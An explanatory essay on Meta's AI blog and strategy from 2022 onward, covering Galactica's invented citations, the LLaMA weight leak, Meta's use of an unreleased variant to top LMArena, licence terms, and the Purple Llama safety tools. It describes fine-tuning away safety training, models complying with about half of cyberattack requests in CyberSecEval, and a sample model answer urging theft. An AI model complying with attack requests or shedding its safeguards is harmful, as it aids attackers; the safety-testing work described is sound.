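# Meta AI's official blog as a record of its AI strategy, 2022 to 2025

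## What the blog is, what it announced and what it left out

Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, publishes a blog about its work in artificial intelligence. Between May 2022 and April 2025 it used the blog to announce a series of large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta let outsiders download these models, at first only researchers it had approved and later almost anyone. It went further in this than most of its large competitors (Fortune, 2025), and it used the blog to give its reasons and describe its precautions. Meta still uses the blog, and published *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* there in July 2026.

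Several terms recur in the posts. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, even "locally on a laptop", as *Introducing Llama 3.1* (Meta, 2024) puts it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, such as teaching it to hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to comply with such requests. Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave badly; *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (Meta, 2023) describes it only as testing for safety. Uplift is how much a model increases someone's ability to do harm compared with the tools they already have, so a model that only repeats what is in any textbook gives very little.

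Researchers signed the early posts. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) lists three authors and credits nine more team members and six advisers on responsible AI. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published nine months later, has no byline, and neither do the launch posts that followed, up to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). These are company statements for which no particular researcher is answerable. Meta still published some signed posts, such as *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), a review of the company's Fundamental AI Research team by Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research. The blog also covers more than model launches. Its front page in April 2024 (Meta, 2024) showed the launch of Llama 3 near a report on a custom chip, a research project on representing the layout of rooms, and a story about a Korean customer that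 had built a mathematics model on Llama 2.

Meta also publishes AI news in its corporate newsroom and in letters that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, writes under his own name. Both are easy to confuse with the blog. The newsroom covers all of Meta's business and sometimes runs the same news as the blog. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023), from the newsroom, shares whole sentences with the blog's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023). But Meta released its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on how it weighs severe risks before releasing a model, through the newsroom, in *Our Approach to Frontier AI*. Meta linked to Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter in favour of open source at the top of the blog's Llama 3.1 post and reused its argument further down. In a July 2025 letter, he wrote more about risk, including the risk that AI becomes "a force focused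 on replacing large swaths of society", as quoted by Fortune.

The posts also link to research papers with the full results, model cards (short standard descriptions of how a developer built a model and what it is for), and licences. Of all these texts, only the licences bind users. Staff also post on social media, where details can differ from the blog's. When Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the LLaMA paper in February 2023, he wrote that Meta releases its models to researchers under GPL v3, a free-software licence that permits commercial use, according to VentureBeat (2023). In its LLaMA blog post the same day, Meta announced a noncommercial licence.

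The main announcements were these:

| Date | Announcement | What Meta presented | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 May 2022 | OPT-175B | A model with 175 billion parameters, smaller versions, code and the training logbook | Approved researchers for the largest model; noncommercial |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Four models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters | Approved researchers; noncommercial |
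| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Base models and conversational versions | Free for research and commercial use |
| 7 December 2023 | Purple Llama | Safety tools for developers | Research and commercial use |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters | General download |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Models with up to 405 billion parameters | General download |
| February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework (newsroom, not the blog) | A policy on risk in release decisions | Not applicable |
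| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 | Scout and Maverick, with 109 and 400 billion parameters, and a preview of Behemoth | General download, except Behemoth |

### Galactica

In November 2022, between the dates of the first two rows, Meta released Galactica, a language model that is not in the table. The paper *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists have too much to read and that search engines cannot organise it for them, and proposes a model that can "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". The Papers with Code team at Meta AI trained the model in sizes from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Meta's model card lists its intended tasks as predicting citations, answering scientific questions, summarising, writing documents and predicting the properties of molecules. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), the model was trained on 48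 million papers, textbooks and reference works, and it beat some larger models on tests of reasoning and mathematics.

The team also released a public demo, which scientists immediately began testing. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that it cited papers that did not exist, some of them attributed to real researchers. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote in a thread quoted by Vice. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked for an encyclopedia article about himself and judged 85 percent of it false. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of an automatic filter.

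Black also expected Galactica's text to slip into real submissions, where reviewers would struggle to spot it, and false citations to spread from there into other papers. The linguist Emily Bender objected more fundamentally that a language model has information only about how words are distributed in its training text, and so has no access to truth. LeCun replied that Galactica was a demo and a convenience, comparable to driver assistance in a car, and that the scientist remained responsible for the science. The Decoder noted in Meta's defence that the flood of machine-made fake news predicted after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had not obviously arrived. Neither defence answers the complaint that the demo invented references, which readers of scientific papers depend on.

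Meta took the demo down on 17 November, two days after its launch. Papers with Code announced on Twitter that it had "paused the demo for now" and that the models were still available to researchers. LeCun's notice, which Vice also quoted, read in part: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

Two insiders gave their accounts a year later. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, wrote in a comment saved by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) that a team of eight had done the work of a much larger one and "lost situational awareness at launch". He said they had released a base model, which had not been fine-tuned to respond to people, "without checks", and had relied on four disclaimers about false output. They had also hoped to collect scientists' questions for later training, but journalists asked about other subjects instead. Pineau told VentureBeat that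 it had been "a low-key release" of a research project, that Meta "probably misjudged" expectations, and that the release should have included a guide to responsible use. Both accounts acknowledge a lack of preparation. Pineau's description of the release as "low-key" is harder to accept, because Meta AI had promoted the public demo as the first step toward a new interface for science.

Searches for a post on Meta's AI blog about Galactica or its withdrawal found nothing. Pineau's ten-year review, published in the same month as her interview, does not mention the model either.

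### The leak of LLaMA's weights

LeCun later said Meta made researchers apply for access to LLaMA because of the reaction to Galactica. The last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, he said, "people threw vitriol at our face". That can be only part of the reason, because Meta had already screened applicants for OPT-175B half a year before Galactica. Meta said in its posts on both OPT-175B and LLaMA that it was limiting access "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

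About a week after Meta began screening requests for LLaMA, someone posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan, according to an editor's note in VentureBeat. Meta had been able to shut down the Galactica website, but it could not recall copies of LLaMA's weights. From early March 2023, people could get the model without the case-by-case approval described in the blog post.

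After the leak, Meta added an update to the top of that post pointing to Llama 2. Neither the update nor the Llama 2 post of July 2023 mentions the leak, though the July post does cite "huge demand" for the first model and more than 100,000 requests for access.

Meta published the number of access requests for LLaMA but not the number it approved, so the figure indicates demand for the model but not how many people received it. It may also leave out people who used the leaked copy, since they had no need to ask. For OPT-175B, Meta published both numbers. A follow-up by the research engineer Susan Zhang (Meta, 2022) reported more than 4,500 requests in under three months and 668 approvals, or about one in seven, each after a manual check.

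Leaving out the leak changes how the two posts read together. In February Meta describes careful screening; in July it describes researchers doing "amazing things" and a decision to open the next model to businesses as well. Someone who knows only the posts would take this for a trial period that went well, but by July outsiders had been using a copy Meta did not control for four months. The timing does not prove that the leak pushed Meta toward a general release, and VentureBeat does not claim this in its note. Still, the leak is an obvious possible influence, and someone reading only the blog would not know to consider it. In her November 2023 review, Pineau called LLaMA "an open pre-trained large language model", which fits what had happened to the model better than the terms on which Meta had released it.

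### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

The problem with the Llama 4 post is a number that Meta did publish. Near the top, Meta credits Maverick, the larger of the two models it was releasing, with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Visitors to the LMArena website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the votes. The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard.

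The model that earned the score was not the one Meta released to the public. Meta described it in small print as "optimized for conversationality", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Within days LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It added that Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. LMArena promised to change its rules and test the public version, as Willison (2025) recorded. The public version ranked around 32nd, below several models that had been out for months, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

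Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". This defence has some merit. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* conceded that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. The blog's sentence is literally accurate, but two bullet points later Meta invites readers to download Maverick without telling them that the download is a different model from the one with the score.

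Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used a crawl of LMArena to identify 43 unreleased Meta models, 27 on the overall leaderboard and 16 on the one for images. This is a problem even if each was an honest attempt at a better model. Ratings from a limited number of votes are noisy, so a company that tests many versions and picks the highest scorer is partly choosing on luck. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest measured score would on average be about two standard errors above their true score. LMArena objected to the framing and said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, but that can't have been true of Maverick in the first days of April. The count of private models does not, however, show which of them Meta chose between, or how much the choice added to the score of 1417.

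A more serious accusation appeared at the same time in an anonymous post, which Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduced. The poster, who claimed to have resigned over the matter, alleged that Meta's leadership had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stages of training, which would let the model learn the answers in advance. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, replied on X, "that's simply not true and we would never do that", as quoted in AI News' *Meta Denies Llama 4 AI Benchmark Cheating Allegations*. The anonymous claim and Al-Dahle's denial do not establish much about what happened.

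Zuckerberg has since admitted that the company optimised the LMArena version for that test, The Decoder reported in its coverage of Meta's delays. In January 2026 LeCun, who was leaving to found a startup, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model on different benchmarks to get higher scores. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quoted the interview. Fortune (2026) also wrote that Meta had admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

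LeCun was leaving on bad terms, which may have coloured his account, but it matches the part that LMArena had documented. It does not support the rumour that Meta trained on test sets, because he described using different models for different benchmarks. He spoke of benchmarks in the plural, however, which suggests that the problem went beyond LMArena. The Llama 4 post compares Maverick with rival models on coding, reasoning, long documents and images, and Meta marked only the LMArena score as coming from an experimental version. If LeCun is right, some of the other comparisons may not describe the downloadable model either, and readers cannot tell from the post which ones.

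### What became of Behemoth

In the same post Meta previewed a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. Meta had trained the smaller models partly to imitate Behemoth's output. It called Behemoth "among the world's smartest LLMs" and reported that the model outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. Meta said it was not releasing Behemoth yet because the model was "still training".

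Readers had some reason to believe Meta's preview of Behemoth. *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) had previewed a model of more than 400 billion parameters in much the same terms, and Meta released it three months later as Llama 3.1 405B. But by May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Behemoth's launch had slipped from April to June and then to "fall or later", and that senior executives were frustrated with the team. Meta had never publicly committed to a date. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that testing had stopped once the company set up a new Superintelligence Lab. Business Ghana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* carried that story with a reply from a Meta spokesperson, who said the company would keep releasing leading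 open models and added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically".

Understanding AI noted that a year later, Meta had still not released Behemoth and had put out no other language model since the preview. Meta returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), it has 30 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of Behemoth's size.

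## What Meta meant by "open": from research access to commercial licences

Meta uses "open" in its posts for different arrangements. For OPT-175B and LLaMA, it meant that researchers Meta had approved could get the weights for noncommercial work. From Llama 2 on, it meant that almost anyone could download the weights for free after accepting Meta's licence. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the work for any purpose. Neither OPT nor any Llama model meets that definition, although Meta called Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 open source in its launch posts.

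### Access for approved researchers

Meta released all the OPT models under the same noncommercial licence, but access depended on size. Anyone could download the smaller models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, while researchers had to apply for OPT-175B.

By late July 2022, Meta had approved 668 applicants from 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research labs. It gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a university or laboratory email address and described their plans in detail. These are reasonable checks against misuse, but they favour people already established in the field. In May Meta had said it hoped "to increase the diversity of voices" in the debate about the ethics of such models, but an independent critic with no publications would have been a low priority.

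Meta shared an unusually large amount with those it approved. It published the training code and the team's full logbook so that others could see what had gone wrong from day to day and how much computing the work had taken, whereas none of the Llama launch posts offers a logbook.

In the LLaMA post Meta writes that "today we are publicly releasing LLaMA", and several paragraphs later that it will grant access "on a case-by-case basis". The paper and the model card were public, but researchers had to apply for the weights at every size. These terms were stricter than OPT's, since anyone could download an OPT model with 30 billion parameters but needed approval for a LLaMA model with 7 billion. LeCun's explanation, that the reaction to Galactica had made Meta cautious, is consistent with the stricter terms. The weights soon leaked, which made the screening ineffective.

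### The community licence

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it stopped screening applicants' research plans and allowed commercial use. Meta's blog post introduced the model as "the next generation of our open source large language model", which implies that the first LLaMA, with its noncommercial licence and application form, had been open source too. The post describes Llama 2 as "free for research and commercial use" and mentions a policy that prohibits some uses, but not the licence's other main conditions.

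Meta kept those conditions largely unchanged in the Llama 3 licence of April 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a marked-up comparison, reproduces the wording.

Under one clause of the licence, a company must ask Meta for a separate licence if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta may grant that licence "in its sole discretion". Because only users in that month count, a start-up that later outgrows the limit keeps its rights to that version. In practice the clause affects a handful of companies that were already very large, such as Google and Apple, and most of them compete with Meta.

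Another clause barred licensees from using the model, or anything it produced, "to improve any other large language model". Developers often train a small model on the answers of a large one, or use a large one to sort training text. Under the Llama 2 licence they could do this only for models derived from Llama 2. Meta itself used Llama 2 to generate training data for the classifiers that selected text for Llama 3, according to its Llama 3 post.

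The licence also includes an acceptable use policy, which bans uses such as weapons development. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta cannot see what people do with a copy on their own machines, so the policy mainly deters companies that worry about being sued. Users also lose their licence if they sue Meta claiming that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property. A publisher that had built a product on Llama would have to give it up before bringing a copyright claim over the model.

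Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to improve other models in July 2024, with Llama 3.1. In the launch post, Meta announced the change and promoted the 405-billion-parameter model as a source of synthetic training data and a teacher for smaller models. The old clause had allowed these uses only within the Llama family. But Meta also added a condition. Anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output must begin the new model's name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama" on a related website or in the documentation.

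*The Llama 4 Herd: Architecture, Training, Evaluation, and Deployment Notes*, an independent survey of the public documents, reports that the Llama 4 licence does not grant rights to Meta's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so the exclusion covers every Llama 4 model that Meta released in April 2025. End users of a product that contains one of the models are exempt. A company based in Munich therefore may not run or fine-tune Maverick, but its staff may use an American company's product built on it.

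The Llama 3.1 licence has no such clause, and it names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for users in the European Economic Area. But heise online's *Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B* reported that Meta would not initially release that model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, a reason the article called "not really concrete".

### The dispute over "open source"

The OSI argues that these restrictions remove freedoms essential to open source. Its definition of open-source software forbids licences that discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity. The 700-million-user clause and the EU exclusion break the rule on persons and groups, and the acceptable use policy breaks the rule on fields of activity. In October 2024 the OSI added a definition for AI systems, which also requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person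 to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta told The Verge that it disagreed with the new definition. It said that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that the older open-source definitions did not capture the complexity of current models.

I think this reply has some force against the requirement on data.

Developers still disagree about what the "source" of a model is, and a company may have no right to publish text that it has licensed or collected from users. But Meta's reply does not address the older objection, because a rule against excluding users or purposes applies to a model as easily as to a program.

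The label can also have legal value. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks, as Kitson explains in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). The dispute has mattered less to most developers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), writes that almost no one complies with rules like "Built with Llama" and that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt. The restrictions matter more to European companies, very large companies, and anyone whose business would suffer if Meta ended the licence.

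### Downloadable weights and disclosure

Someone who has a model's weights still may not know what data went into it or who prepared that data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a project led from Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on how much of this they disclose. Meta's results fell sharply in the third edition:

| Edition | Meta model | Meta's score | Average of all developers |
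| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 54 | 37 |
| 2024 | Llama 2 | 60 | 58 |
| 2025 | Llama 4 | 31 | 40 |

The researchers used the same 100 questions in 2023 and 2024 but overhauled them for 2025, so Meta's drop from 60 to 31 partly reflects a different test. The group of companies they scored also changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that scores fell across the industry. Comparing Meta with the average is more reliable, and Meta went from 17 points above the average in 2023 to 9 below it in 2025.

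Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* explains each mark. Meta earned five points on the first twenty questions, which concern training data. It disclosed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its assistant, and it named its web crawler. It did not disclose whose data it had licensed, how it paid the people who produced data, or how it filtered what it collected. It also scored zero on whether it described the data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, a question the researchers based on the OSI's definition of open-source AI.

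Some of the zeros are harsh. Meta reported using 7.38 million processor-hours to train Scout and Maverick, but received no point because the researchers wanted the number of calculations. Even so, Meta disclosed much less about how it made Llama 4 than it had about OPT-175B in 2022, although few people could get OPT-175B and far more could download Llama 4.

### The reasons Meta gave

In 2022 Meta's main reason for openness was scientific. It wrote in the OPT post that researchers needed access "to conduct reproducible research" and that only a few rich laboratories had it. Meta repeated part of this argument almost word for word in the LLaMA post, and added that smaller models would help people without large computers.

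By July 2023 Meta was addressing businesses. The Llama 2 post promises "economic and social opportunities" for start-ups and entrepreneurs who could not afford to build such a model, and names Microsoft as the preferred partner. In the same post, Meta began to argue that openness makes AI safer. In the April 2024 post on Llama 3, it ended its case for openness with the words "This is good for Meta, and it is good for society."

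The post explains the benefit to Meta only in general terms, such as better products and a healthier market. Zuckerberg was more specific in his July 2024 letter. As heise online summarises it, Meta can afford to give its models away because they are not its main source of income. He wanted Llama to become the industry standard, as Linux had in operating systems, and other companies to build tools around it. He also complained about Apple, citing "the way they tax developers, the arbitrary rules they apply". Meta reaches many of its users through Apple's phones and has to accept Apple's terms, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor in the same way for AI. He offered customers independence from any one supplier, control of their own data, and running costs about half those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

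This is the most convincing of Meta's explanations, because it shows what the company stood to gain. It also depends on circumstances that can change. Giving a model away costs little only while the company is not trying to sell access to it, and a model becomes a standard only if it is good enough. Digital Trends' *Meta unveils Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open source model yet* quotes Zuckerberg as writing of the following year, "we expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry," but Llama 4 did not meet that expectation.

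In the Llama 3.1 post, published the same day as the letter, Meta cited Zuckerberg's argument that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small few". Free weights help with this because a company that holds a copy cannot lose access when a supplier raises its prices or shuts down a service. But under the licence, Meta still decides which of the largest companies may use the model and can end the rights of anyone who breaches its terms.

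In February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, Meta began to emphasise the national benefits of open models. Open sourcing AI, it wrote in its newsroom, is "essential for cementing America's position as a leader in technological innovation". This argument is awkward because developers in China can download the published weights as easily as those in California. Meta's answer is that America gains when the rest of the world builds on American models. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, made that case in October 2026, saying he expected Chinese developers to use Meta's latest open model and considered this a good outcome, according to Kitson.

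Each new reason Meta gave for openness suited the people it was then trying to persuade, from researchers to businesses to the American government. The reasons may still be true, and several are compatible. But a reader of any single post would not learn how much Meta's case for openness had changed.

### From "today's AI models" to Muse

In the Llama 2 post, Meta called an open approach right for "today's AI models", a phrase it used three times, and also wrote of "today's AI technologies" and "today's large language models". Repeating "today's" may have been deliberate caution or only a habit of style, but it meant Meta could later withhold a more capable model without contradicting what it had written. The qualifier is missing from Meta's statements in the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 posts, and by February 2025 Meta was writing that open sourcing AI "is not optional".

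Zuckerberg returned to this caution in July 2025, in his letter on "personal superintelligence", by which he meant AI that surpasses human abilities and helps each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He still promised to share the benefits widely, but people can use a model through an app without having its weights.

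Meta did that with its next major model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), published on 8 April, announced that the model was available through the company's website and app, and to selected developers through a private preview of an API, which lets their software send requests to Meta's servers. Meta did not release the model's weights, and the post neither mentions open source nor explains the change. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the release as a pivot from the earlier strategy. Zuckerberg said on Threads the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

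Meta has since released the weights of two Muse models. The first, on 10 August 2026, was Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a small model that Meta trained to imitate a larger Muse model. It carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which is standard, OSI-approved and places no limit on the user's size, location or purpose. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". The OSI's definition of open source AI also requires information about training data, so the licence alone does not settle whether Glimmer meets it. The licence does show that Meta could have dropped the Llama restrictions if it had wanted to.

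Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta promised that day to open the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. In an essay of more than 6,000 words published alongside the release, Zuckerberg returned to the argument about concentrated power and called "balance of power" the foundation of safety, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would open that version, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

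Meta released the larger open model on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gave its size as 816 billion parameters and announced a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reported that Meta had started from version 1.2 and given it extra safety training. Developers may adapt the model and build it into their own software without paying. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. (Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a month.) Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

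Meta thus returned to restrictive terms for its stronger open model two months after releasing Glimmer without them. According to Lambert, the terms also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use that output to train other models, which Meta had expressly allowed since Llama 3.1. He adds that other model developers use similar revenue thresholds to claim a share of hosting companies' earnings. If Meta has the same aim, its 2024 business case for open models has weakened, because it would now lose money by letting others sell its models freely.

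A few days before Muse Spark Open, Meta introduced Muse Wonder, a more advanced model whose weights it is not releasing. According to Kitson, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. In July 2024, Meta had released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then its most capable model.

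## What Meta meant by "safe": from bias research to tools for developers

In 2022 Meta treated the safety of language models as a research problem. In the OPT-175B post, Meta wrote that restricted access was slowing work to "mitigate known issues such as bias and toxicity" (toxicity is insulting or hateful text). It hoped that outside researchers would use the model to measure these harms and find ways to reduce them, but offered no remedy itself. In the LLaMA post, Meta added "the potential for generating misinformation" and hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

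These are all faults in a model's output that can hurt people even when nobody intends harm. By April 2024 Meta was also naming deliberate harms. In the Llama 3 post, it reported testing for chemical, biological and cyber security misuse. The safety post published with Llama 3.1 that July, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), also covers child safety and privacy, and uses the phrase "catastrophic risks". In the Llama 4 post, Meta wrote of mitigating "the most severe risks" without naming them, and the only harm it discussed in detail was left-leaning political bias.

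Publishing a model's weights is an easy way to address bias, because researchers need the weights to study it and can do little damage with them. Publishing is harder to justify when the concern is weapons, because attackers would get the weights too.

### The argument that openness is safer

"And we believe it's safer," Meta wrote of open release in the Llama 2 post. Its reason was that developers and researchers everywhere could stress-test the models and solve problems "fast, as a community", while Meta's own teams learned from how others used them. For the conclusion to follow, four things have to be true:

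- Many people can test the model.
- They report the faults they find.
- The fixes reach the copies that people are using.
- The gain is greater than the harm done by people who misuse the model.

The claim about testing is the best supported. By December 2023 Meta was counting over 100 million downloads of Llama models. Downloads don't measure testing, but someone who has the weights can examine a model's internal workings, or retrain it and see what changes, which nobody can do through a chat window. Companies with closed models can hire outside testers, as Meta did for Llama 2, but the company chooses who they are.

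Outsiders are less certain to report faults to Meta, because someone who finds a way around a model's refusals may prefer to use it. In its posts on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4, Meta does not say how many faults outsiders reported or how many it fixed as a result.

The main objection is that Meta can't make users adopt its fixes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, but a fix for Llama is a new set of weights that each user decides whether to install. Meta said in the Llama 2 post that it planned to release updated versions. A careful developer would want them, although one who had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat that work. An attacker would keep the old version and could fine-tune away its safety training. In Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, the journalist Casey Newton wrote that once Llama 3.1 is online, "it is out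 of Meta's hands", whereas Meta's rivals can still shut down a system that goes wrong.

Zuckerberg replied to such worries in his July 2024 letter by distinguishing intentional harm from unintentional harm, which an AI system causes without the people running it meaning it to. He put most fears about AI in the unintentional category, including most science-fiction catastrophes, and argued that open systems should be safer here because more people can scrutinise them. "Historically, open source software has been more secure for this reason," he wrote. On intentional harm, he argued that the starting point should be whether a model helps an attacker more than a quick Google search would. According to TIME's summary of his argument, he also expected "large-scale actors" such as governments and big companies to use their greater computing power to hold smaller bad actors in check.

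The Llama 2 argument partly holds, because fixes do spread where the harm is unintended. A shop whose chatbot gives customers dangerous advice will want the corrected version and install it. But the comparison with software is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can yet read a model's billions of numbers that way, and retraining may fix one fault while leaving close variants of it.

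Zuckerberg's reply on intentional harm depends on the model adding little to a search engine and on defenders being stronger than attackers, not on fixes. Defenders may well be stronger in computer security, where they can use more machines than attackers to look for the same weaknesses. Computing power helps much less against a pathogen, because the defence also needs vaccines and hospitals. Newton found Zuckerberg's arguments "sound enough today", when models did little more than repeat their training data, but doubted they would hold for software that could "reason, scheme, and execute complex plans".

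### Purple Llama and Llama Guard

In December 2023 Meta launched Purple Llama, a project to give developers free safety tools and tests. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and a purple team does both. The first release contained Llama Guard, a filter for conversations, and CyberSecEval, a set of security tests. In the announcement Meta also recommended that developers check everything that goes into or comes out of a language model.

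Llama Guard is itself a language model, a fine-tuned copy of the smallest Llama 2. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, illustrate it with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. The developer's software handles the message in these steps:

1. Before the main model sees the question, the software sends it to Llama Guard with an instruction to check the user's messages. The request includes a list of hazard categories and a description of what each one forbids. The standard list has six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.
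2. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the answer is "unsafe", lists the codes of the categories on a second line. Asking how to buy a tiger is safe, so the software passes the question on.
3. The main model writes an answer. In the example, it advises the user to go to the zoo and steal one.
4. The software sends the whole conversation back to Llama Guard, this time with an instruction to check the model's messages. The verdict is "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning.
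5. The software withholds the answer, or does whatever else the developer has decided. Llama Guard only gives the verdict.

Checking the question and the answer separately matters because an innocent question can get a harmful answer. The categories are part of the request, so a developer can change the policy by editing text, without retraining the filter.

Inan and colleagues scored the filter on how well it picks out unsafe messages without flagging safe ones, where 1 is perfect. They compared it with OpenAI's moderation service and with Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments.

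| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's own, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, model answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own test sets means little, because Meta's staff had labelled those examples under the same six categories used to train it. The rival tools have no category for some of them, such as illegal weapons. On the other two sets, which are fairer, Llama Guard was about as good as the best existing tool. It was still useful because developers could run and adapt it themselves. But every filter did much worse on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations between people and chatbots. Llama Guard's training data was also almost all in English and thin in places. Of nearly 14,000 labelled examples,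 only 89 had a user message about suicide or self-harm.

Filtering also makes models refuse more harmless requests, a drawback that Meta's posts leave out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's research paper on the Llama 3 family, reports that in English, filtering both input and output with Llama Guard 3 cut the largest model's rate of harmful answers by 86 percent but roughly doubled its rate of refusing harmless requests. In French, harmful answers fell by 59 percent and mistaken refusals rose by 29 percent.

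### CyberSecEval and prompt injection

The first CyberSecEval, described in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), measured how often a model writes insecure code and how often it helps with a cyberattack. For the code test, the researchers wrote 189 rules that detect 50 kinds of bad practice in eight programming languages. They used the rules to find risky lines in published software, then gave a model either the ten lines before each one or a plain description of the task. They then ran the same rules on the model's code to check for the same kind of mistake.

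For the attack test, security staff wrote fragments of requests. The team combined these and had a language model rephrase them into 1,000 prompts across ten types of attack activity. Other language models then judged whether each answer would help an attacker.

Across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, 30 percent of the code was insecure, and the models complied with 53 percent of the attack requests (52 percent in a later passage of the paper). Models that were better at coding did worse on both tests. In manual checks, the detection rules caught only 79 percent of the insecure code but rarely flagged secure code, so the true share of insecure code was probably nearer 36 percent.

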